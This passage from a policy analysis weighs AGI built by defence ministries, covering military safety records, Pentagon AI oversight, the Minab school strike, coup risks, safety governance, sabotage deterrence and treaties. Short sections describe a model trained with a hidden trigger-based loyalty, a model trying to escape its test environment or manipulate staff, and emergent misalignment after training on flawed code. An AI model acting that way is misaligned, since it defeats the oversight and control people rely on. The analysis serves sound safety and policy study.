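| France | Defence AI agency (AMIAD) | About €300 million a year | A classified supercomputer | Defence ministry |

None of these programmes has AGI as its stated goal. South Korea's is the most explicitly competitive. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build models that reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. With that target, the government is planning to follow the leading developers closely, and it depends on them to advance first. It eliminates teams as the programme goes on, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, after finding that Naver's model relied on a component from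 Alibaba's Qwen.

The UAE's programme shows how quickly a follower can fall further behind. Abu Dhabi's government-owned Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That was roughly a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4, released the same year. By mid-2025, xAI had trained Grok 4 with about 130 times Falcon's compute. The UAE has since agreed to host a 1 GW data centre for OpenAI and its partners, but the chips need American export licences.

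France comes closest to having a frontier AI programme inside its defence ministry. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, was founded in 2024, employs its own engineers and develops AI for uses such as analysing sonar recordings. But for general-purpose models, the ministry signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral, much as the Pentagon did with American suppliers. Britain's government has a £500 million unit to support domestic AI companies and an institute that tests developers' models, but it does not train a frontier model either.

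Dependence on American companies could change these governments' minds. Chen and Li cite a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test its latest model before release. The US government had also temporarily used export controls to limit foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A state that expects more such restrictions has a good reason to pay for its own model, even one a year behind.

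### Who could lead by 2035?

The United States is the most likely leader in 2035, and China is the only other country that could plausibly lead. Campos's 35% chance of Chinese companies catching up by 2035 looks too high if American companies keep expanding and AI keeps speeding up their research, but it may be too low if a power shortage, a crash or the loss of Taiwan's factories stops those companies around 2030. The chance that the Chinese state would direct the winning project is smaller, because Beijing would first have to decide that AGI is worth a national effort. The 2025 workshop gave an American government laboratory a 4% chance of getting there first, and a PLA laboratory's chance is lower because it has fewer chips to draw on.

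South Korea, Japan and a European consortium could follow within a year or so of the frontier, as long as they can still buy chips and download other developers' open-weight models. The UAE could too, if the US government allowed it. India and Britain would need to spend several times what they have planned to do the same. Europe has the best chance of doing more than following, though it is a small one. If the frontier stopped moving, European governments could afford the roughly $50 billion for a machine the size of Colossus 2, but they would have to agree on where to put it and persuade their best researchers to come home.

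## Would AGI built by a defence organisation be safer or more dangerous?

A defence organisation would probably protect AGI from theft better than a company could, and it could stop work more easily if its leaders wanted to. But it would face less outside scrutiny, want a more obedient system, and put AI and weapons under the same command. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control therefore has more reason to favour a defence project than someone who mainly fears that people will misuse it.

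### Do armed forces take dangerous technology seriously?

Campos and Ace thought that AGI built by a defence organisation would not be safer. They claimed that national defence organisations have a poor record of caring whether a powerful technology is dangerous. It is easy to find cases that support this claim.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, most of the lithium in the fuel, would hardly react, but it produced extra tritium, which caused much more fusion. The task force went ahead even though the winds had become less favourable overnight. Fallout reached several inhabited islands, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate Rongelap, the worst affected. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of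 whom died that September. Less than four weeks after Bravo, the task force fired the next bomb in the series, which also far exceeded its predicted yield. The designers had made an honest mistake about physics, but testing near inhabited islands with so little margin for error was a choice. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission shared the blame, since its laboratory designed the bomb.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was worse. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its work in secret, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine producer. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and officials blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

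The US Navy's reactor programme is strong evidence against Campos and Ace. Since the submarine *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, the Navy has run reactors for more than 7,000 combined years without an accident that released harmful amounts of radiation. Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but neither reactor leaked significantly. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme for about three decades, personally interviewed officers who wanted to join. The director now serves an eight-year term and answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department, so an impatient superior can't easily overrule or replace them. The Soviet navy used similar technology but had several fatal reactor accidents, including one on the submarine K-19 in 1961.

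Armed forces can be very careful, but it depends on who is in charge and who would get hurt. American crews slept a few metres from their reactors, and an accident could have ended the whole programme. The people in danger from Bravo and Sverdlovsk were mostly outsiders. An AGI that escaped control would threaten its owners too, so a ministry has good reason to be careful, as long as its leaders believe this could happen.

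### Protection against theft

Armed forces have counterintelligence services, guarded sites and staff with security clearances. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. A ministry could also keep its training computers disconnected from the internet, which is hard for a company that has to serve customers.

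But governments have lost some of their best-protected secrets. Soviet spies got the design of the plutonium bomb out of Los Alamos. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of files from the National Security Agency. A few years later an unknown group published some of the agency's hacking tools, and other states used one of them in the most damaging cyberattacks of 2017.

A single project also gives spies only one target. Suppose four companies each have a 10% chance of having their best model stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A single project would probably attract more determined attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, but it would still be safer if its risk stayed below 34%. This assumes that all four models are equally worth stealing. If one company is well ahead, its security matters most.

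The government could also get much of this benefit by imposing military security rules on companies, without running the project itself.

### Freedom to slow down

A company that pauses for six months may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic acknowledged this pressure by allowing itself to lower its required safeguards if a less careful developer overtook it. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that if a government project replaced the companies, it could set a single threshold for pausing without worrying that the least careful American developer would benefit. A ministry would also still have its budget after a pause.

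Defence ministries build weapons because they are afraid of other countries. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several other scientists on the project later blamed their haste on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. She would therefore keep the analysts who track foreign AI projects separate from the people building AGI, because the builders might benefit from alarming estimates.

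The Pentagon currently seems to want speed above all. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes a January 2026 strategy that puts speed first and calls for an "AI first" fighting force. The leaders of a defence project would be freer to stop than those of a company, but they might well be less willing to do so.

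### Who would check the work?

When a company sells a model, millions of users and many independent researchers can look for faults. They see much less of the models the company uses only internally. A classified project would show outsiders almost nothing, though it would have official overseers that companies lack. Congress could question its leaders, and an inspector general could demand its records.

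GAO's findings suggest that the Pentagon has not made oversight of its own AI a priority. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The working council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said this was because the division was busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI.

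The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that February, or 126 for each of the three employees. The armed services and agencies also have their own staff for responsible AI, so this ratio overstates the problem. According to Legis1, another GAO report found that staff cuts and reorganisation had also weakened the office that independently tests weapons, affecting its oversight of 173 programmes.

The unfilled posts are weak evidence about how an AGI project would be staffed, because such a project would have far more money and attention than this small division. They are stronger evidence that the Pentagon can adopt AI quickly while leaving its safety office mostly empty. The public knows about the vacancies only because GAO could publish its report, and GAO might have to classify a similar report on a secret AGI project.

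Congress may tighten the reporting rules for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal that would cover companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon about the theft of a model within 72 hours, and about worrying model behaviour within seven days of determining that it is serious. As described, these rules apply to contractors, so a model trained in the Pentagon's own laboratory would need separate rules.

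### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the strike killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Other counts are slightly lower.

The military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and then order the strike. Maven also used language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

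Whether AI contributed to the mistake is disputed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign thought the site had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades, and that the analysts had missed the school or failed to record it. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. An AI system that compared old and new satellite images, or searched the internet, might have prevented the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reported that a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the target.

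In September Bloomberg reported on an unpublished Pentagon investigation into the Minab school strike. According to the summary in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the findings blamed outdated intelligence, an incorrect label for the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Some analysts had noticed the new walls, separate entrances and playground, but this information never reached the main targeting database.

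Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision. It also reported that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts are mostly compatible. People made the original mistake, and fast planning with AI probably gave them less time to notice it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify an organisation's existing failures. But more AI might also help. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps.

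The aftermath of the strike is more worrying for an AGI project than the mistake itself. Newsweek reported in late November, nine months after the strike, that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after an attack does grave harm to civilians. The military may not even have the records needed for an audit or public account. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson told reporters that the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had been used in specific earlier airstrikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the military's early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, though that does not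 prove that AI was the cause.

Amodei's uncertainty suggests one advantage of building in-house. Engineers working for the military could learn more from a model's mistakes than a supplier that can't see how the military uses the model.

### What would the system learn to refuse?

Developers train commercial models to decline some requests, for example by rewarding them for refusing to help build a weapon. A military has legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. Its analysts have to read about bombs and poisons, and a model that refused a request during an attack could lead to deaths.

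The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" appears in a contract document that Biddle obtained. OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the wording. However, the records request covered only final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The Pentagon evidently wanted this wording, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it.

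The request was consistent with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which, according to GAO, says that responsible AI means using models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. If the Pentagon trained its own model, it could set the refusal rate itself without an outside company to object.

Training a model to comply with harmful requests could also make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with hidden security flaws. The model then began giving harmful answers on other subjects, such as saying that AI should enslave people. This did not happen when the users in the examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. A ministry might therefore avoid the problem by making the lawful military purpose clear in its training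 data, but it would have to test whether this worked.

Obedience also has a safety benefit, because people can correct or switch off an obedient system. A model that refuses orders on moral grounds might refuse to be switched off. Deciding whom a system should obey is hard when its users' orders, their commander's orders and the law conflict.

### One Western project or several?

A defence project could exist alongside other AGI projects. But Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading laboratories would merge, and a government that saw AGI as a weapon might shut down any laboratory that stayed out. Researchers at Forethought have argued in detail against putting all Western AGI development into a single project, although they are very unsure about it.

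Their main concern is concentration of power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to stay in business, so many people and organisations get access. A single project could keep its best system for itself and would be closely tied to the government. Congress could require the project to share access and submit to checks and balances. But a later government could drop those rules, whereas competition between companies does not depend on anyone's good intentions.

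The other effects are less clear. A merger would end the race between American companies, but regulation could moderate that race too, and competition sometimes pushes companies to be safer. Pooling their chips might give the United States a bigger lead over China and so more time to be careful, or it might alarm China into speeding up. A merger could also either increase or reduce theft. The researchers' best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

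Some critics compare each attempt to build AGI to a draw from an urn that contains some catastrophic outcomes. If one bad AGI could ruin everything, fewer attempts are better. Five projects, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, would have a 23% chance of producing at least one if their risks were independent (1 − 0.95⁵). But laboratories use similar methods, so if one company's alignment techniques fail, the others' will probably fail too, and the risk from five projects would be closer to the risk from one.

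Another objection is that concentration of power among people matters only if people stay in control of AI. Anyone who thinks AI is likely to take over should worry more about takeover than about who holds power, and might accept a single project if it were more careful.

Others think a merger would slow progress a lot. They point to nuclear fusion, where governments spent decades backing mainly one type of reactor while other designs got little money. A slowdown would be bad for someone who wants to beat China but good for someone who wants more time for safety research.

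Two compromises would keep some of the benefits of central control without giving one office the only advanced AI. One central project could do the pretraining and the main safety tests, and five or more companies could then adapt the model and sell it. Alternatively, a coalition could build several AGIs on separate clusters at the same pace. Both plans seem better than a full merger under a defence ministry, though they would need the companies and the government to keep to an agreement.

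### Could an army of AI systems make a coup easier?

A coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, police have to arrest politicians and officials have to keep working for the new rulers. American soldiers must obey lawful orders but have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful ones, such as an order to fire on peaceful protesters. This duty gives an officer who objects a legal defence and makes it harder for a plotter to know who would follow orders.

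In August 1991, hardliners who had detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have lawmakers dragged out, and that he had not carried out the order. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

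This protection does not always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese leadership replaced him and other units opened fire. Refusal limits coups when enough people refuse at once and plotters can't quickly replace them.

AI that obeyed a single chain of command would remove much of this limit. Whoever was at the top could use it to plan operations, monitor opponents, run cyberattacks and, with enough robots and drones, replace soldiers. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all respond to an order the same way, unlike a thousand soldiers. A few people could then attempt what used to need an army. Even without robots, AI could replace the analysts and officials whose refusal to work would otherwise stop a new regime from functioning.

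Developers could train the system to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must. But an emergency order often looks lawful at first, and a president could appoint lawyers who approve it. A model that rarely refuses orders would also offer less protection. It would be safer to require several people from different institutions to approve the most dangerous uses, much as American forces require at least two people to handle a nuclear weapon. The state could also use models from several developers, so that no one person controlled them all.

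A secret loyalty would be harder to prevent. A small group inside the project could train the model to behave normally until a particular person gave it a specific instruction. Independent teams with access to the training data might discover this, but a highly classified project would have few people who could check.

A company could also train a model with a secret loyalty, and an executive with AGI would be dangerous. But a company does not start with command of an army. When a private developer supplies the armed forces, at least two organisations would have to cooperate to misuse the AGI, or one would have to deceive the other. A defence ministry that built its own AGI would have the model, the weapons and the people authorised to use both.

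### Can rules make a government project safer?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* neither supports nor opposes a government takeover. It asks how to reduce the risks if one happens. It promises four priorities but gives only three. The project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, remain able to abandon rapid development, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI exists. The seven safety features are:

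1. **Reporting.** Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous capability. Staff can also send urgent warnings or formally dissent.
2. **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, and so can the president. A longer halt needs approval from more senior people.
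3. **A board.** Civilian technical experts decide whether the project may train a larger model or use a new one for research. Congress gives their decisions legal force.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks whether the safety work is effective, and another estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
5. **A geopolitics division.** Its staff track foreign AI projects and plan for crises, including the theft of the model and an attempted coup by people within the project.
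6. **A verification project.** A national laboratory develops ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement on AI.
7. **A plan for automated research.** The board limits how much authority AI researchers may have and how much they may speed up the work.

The pause system is the most detailed. An engineer who saw a model trying to break out of its test environment would call a designated colleague, who would stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams, and the board would make the final decision on resuming. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. A saboteur could abuse the system, but the halt would soon need the agreement of someone senior to continue.

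Even if nobody raised an alarm, the project would have to stop at checkpoints before and after pretraining, before using the model internally, and before giving it more access or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. More than a simple majority of the board would have to agree. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses would probably be necessary.

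A similar board already exists for the buildings where the United States makes and maintains nuclear weapons. It has up to five expert members, no more than three from the same party. It can inspect and advise, but the Energy Department doesn't have to follow its recommendations. An AGI board would need much more power, and a president in a hurry to build AGI would have good reason to oppose it.

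Hastings-Woodhouse largely leaves concentration of power out of the analysis, and the safety features are weakest against that risk. If the board followed the nuclear model, the president would appoint it. The plan for responding to a coup from within includes emergency shutdowns or military intervention. Intervention might work against a group of rogue engineers, but not if the plotters were the commanders who ran the project.

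### What would a later date change?

More years of alignment research would help any developer, and would help a government project most if it had to justify each step with a safety case. Better methods could shorten the project's pauses and would give its board more evidence to judge. But the benefit depends on why AGI was late. If AGI needed a new design, some of the research on today's models might not apply.

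Slower change would also give Congress time to create a board with real powers, fill its seats and test it on less dangerous models. Other developers would have time to come close to the leader, so one project would be less likely to have the only advanced system. The United States will hold presidential elections in 2028 and 2032, so anyone designing a project for the 2030s can't know who will control it. That gives them good reason to want rules that would hold under a president they distrust.

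Greater state capacity would have the opposite effect. By 2035 a defence ministry might have its own large data centres and experienced researchers, so it would depend less on companies that could object. More of its surveillance, logistics and weapons would probably be automated, so fewer people could refuse an order. More countries might also have enough chips to run a stolen model, which would make theft more damaging.

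Better alignment could also make a coup easier. A leader who could not rely on an AI system to follow orders would take a big risk by using it to seize power. If researchers learned to make AI reliably obedient before anyone settled who may command it, AGI that arrives after 2030 would be less likely to escape human control but more useful to someone planning a coup.

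## How would state projects affect arms races and treaties?

If a government announced it was building AGI, its rivals would have a reason to speed up their own work or to attack the project. Negotiations might also become easier, because a government can promise to stop its own project but has to force a company to stop. But military laboratories are secret, so rivals would find such a promise hard to check.

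### How could a race start?

If the Pentagon said it would build AGI, Chinese planners would ask what the system could do to China. A model that can manage a supply chain can probably also plan an attack or break into a network, so they could not tell from the technology that the project was defensive. American officials could promise not to use the system aggressively, but China could not verify this, because the satellites that countries use to count missile silos can't show what a data centre is training.

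China's leaders could respond by speeding up their own AGI work or by sabotaging the American project. Washington would probably take either response as proof that it was right to start, and spend more. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which each side makes itself safer in a way that makes the other feel less safe.

Suspicion alone can start an arms race. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built up its own. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a few.

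A state project would not automatically start a race, though. In the 2025 Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller points out that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the work and try to put it to better use. Americans have talked about a Manhattan Project for AGI since 2024, and China has still not announced one.

### Is speed or uncertainty more dangerous?

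The collection's contributors disagree about the source of the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks it comes from a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's progress and intentions. She expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years and thinks a faster, more open race would be safer. AGI might even help leaders foresee how a rival would react in a crisis. Her argument assumes that governments can see roughly how large each other's training runs are and how well the models perform. A classified military project would hide both, so by her reasoning one that took until the late 2030s would be especially dangerous.

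Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors skimp on safety to stay ahead. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. He also worries that a state might attack because it believes a rival's AI is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If that happens later, governments will have more time to set up the safety standards and inspections he wants.

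James Fearon doubts that building AGI first would give a state a decisive military advantage. To escape nuclear retaliation, the state would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or block every means of delivering them. It could never rehearse either, and the enemy could respond with decoys, command systems disconnected from outside networks, or bombs smuggled in ahead of time. Fearon notes that even North Korea, with a tiny economy, can deter an invasion by the United States. He is more worried that AGI would help terrorists make biological weapons, a risk that the United States and China both have reason to reduce.

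Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, whether or not Fearon is right. He therefore advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential. A state project would make that advice hard to follow, because a defence secretary asking Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars would have to say that AGI could decide the next war, and Chinese officials would hear this too.

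### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten to disable each other's projects, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

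The threatened attacks would start with spying on the project. A state might then covertly corrupt a training run, launch open cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are feasible because frontier data centres are large and hot, and moving them underground would take years. They want states to explain this sequence of escalation to each other in advance and to build data centres away from cities. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, partly because rivals would notice it and try to stop it.

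Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose in a successful attack. Suppose a project costs $200 billion and its leaders value being first at $10 trillion. If sabotage only wrecks the project, going ahead is worthwhile on average unless the sabotage has more than a 98% chance of working. To deter such leaders, the threat has to include something worse, such as a risk of war.

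Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM would be useful even if a rival continued its AI project. The rival would have to spend money on protection, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. These benefits amount to slowing a determined rival, which is much less than the stable standoff that the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

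Another difficulty is deciding when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that threats can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But outsiders may not notice when the threshold has been crossed. METR needed Anthropic's confidential data to estimate how much the company's research had sped up, and the estimate was still very uncertain. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information than METR did.

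Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence requires a state to know who attacked it, while sabotage is easy to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project even if nobody knows who did it. That is true, but a government whose training run failed for ordinary technical reasons might blame a rival and retaliate.

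Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not reassuring, because covert sabotage delayed the programme but was followed by open force, against a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and enriched more uranium than before. The United States bombed the main enrichment sites in June 2025, and by the end of February 2026 it was at war with Iran, partly over the nuclear programme.

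### What changes if the target is a military laboratory?

A military project would probably be harder to hack than a company but easier to bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, so a foreign state has many ways to interfere quietly. A military laboratory would close off many of them, but a worried rival would then have fewer mild options and be closer to a choice between doing nothing and launching missiles.

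Mueller notes that the size and variety of the American AI industry make it hard to cripple. If the government moved the best chips and researchers to one base, a few missiles could do much more damage. Spreading the project over several sites would reduce this risk but make the project somewhat less efficient and harder to keep secret.

An attack on a company's data centre could cut off hospitals, banks and foreign customers. An attack on a purely military site might be easier to justify because the site would have fewer civilian users, but the victim would be more likely to treat it as the start of a war. Mueller warns that attacks on an enemy's military AI could look like preparation for a wider assault. If the same site also supported nuclear command or missile warning, the victim might think a nuclear strike was coming.

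Other RAND researchers prefer defence to threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as nuclear powers protected enough of their weapons to survive a first strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both approaches conflict with MAIM, which requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable. A later arrival favours resilience because states would have the years they need to bury data centres and build backups, making threats to disable them less credible.

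### What would winning achieve?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks people who favour a race what they would do after winning it. If the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, China would know that AGI is possible and have strong reason to hurry. The United States could attack Chinese projects, share AGI with China, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern thinks advocates of racing rarely say which they would choose, or why a government would actually do it.

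The early nuclear age supports this worry. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The best reply is that AGI could improve itself, so a one-year lead might become permanent, unlike a lead in bombs. But if a permanent lead is likely, rivals have more reason to attack to prevent it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman develop this argument in "The Manhattan Trap". According to the summary in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they argue that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy.

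According to an essay on the legal and security site Lawfare, AI competition also has no finish line. RAND researchers think a country that loses the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that follow.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the Manhattan Project is the wrong model even for a country determined to lead. Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They say a crash programme would make countries compete on power plants and data centres, which would favour China because it planned to build 150 nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. They would prefer an open, civilian programme, modelled on Apollo, that would also spread AI through the economy and pay for research into other methods.

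Their point about China is more convincing if AGI arrives late than if it arrives early. China's shortage of chips currently limits what it can do with its electricity, but that shortage may be much smaller by 2035. It is less clear that a civilian label would reassure Beijing. Apollo was a race against Moscow, and Mueller expects rivals to trust actions over words, so an Apollo-style programme would have to publish a lot and keep the armed forces at some distance.

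### Who would build AGI under an agreement?

On 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel was still in development in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the two governments also planned to share methods for testing advanced models. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

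None of this limits who may build AGI. The table compares four proposals that would do so, or at least change who takes part. The times are rough estimates based mostly on past agreements.

| Arrangement | Who builds AGI | Who can stop it | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with verification | Companies or states, within agreed limits | Each government at home; chip exporters, by refusing to supply a violator | About 3 years for two countries, 10 or more for a worldwide treaty with inspectors |
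| Allied public-private partnership | The United States, its allies and their companies | Member governments, above all the United States | Perhaps 2 years for a pilot, 5 or more for a full project |
| Open global investment | One or more companies with shareholders around the world | The host government, and shareholders to some extent | Can start at once; legal guarantees take longer |
| Joint international laboratory | An organisation that many governments own | Its member states, by vote | 5 to 20 years |

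In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a treaty with verification, modelled on nuclear controls. Each country would regulate large training runs, and an international agency would check that it did. Countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. To make this enforceable, suppliers would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each sale. Auditors could send a coded question to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

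Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that this will not work. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's weapons. To verify what an AI model is for, they might need to see its code and training data, which are valuable military and commercial secrets. Brundage is more hopeful. He proposes that each country account for how it uses most of its chips, until the rest, or "dark compute", is too small to matter.

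That remainder would have to be very small. If the world had 44 million H100-equivalents and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 1% could still perform a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a week. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, but according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less, so even a hidden run below the threshold could produce a very capable model. An undeclared project would also need chips for experiments, which would make it easier to find, but inspectors would probably still have to look at researchers and methods as well as hardware.

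Military laboratories make verification even harder. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons sites to inspectors, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. If AI rules included similar exemptions, a state could avoid them by moving its project onto a military base.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a less demanding arrangement, a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry digital marks or run on separate hardware, so that others could tell it from civilian AI. A separate military AGI project might satisfy this rule quite easily. Rivals would then know where the project was but would still be uncertain about its capabilities.

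How long a treaty takes depends mostly on how many countries it covers and how intrusive the checks are. The first Soviet-American agreement to limit nuclear missiles took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, and relied on satellites instead of inspectors. Work on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors and covers almost every country, began in 1980, and the treaty took effect in 1997. Talks starting in January 2027 would produce a treaty in mid-2029 at the first pace and in 2044 at the second. A worldwide treaty is therefore realistic only if AGI arrives very late, though a limited deal between the United States and China could come sooner.

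Belfield also proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at sites with strict security. They would begin with a pilot, increase the investment if it worked, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Besides money, the allies would contribute Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies that are essential to making advanced chips.

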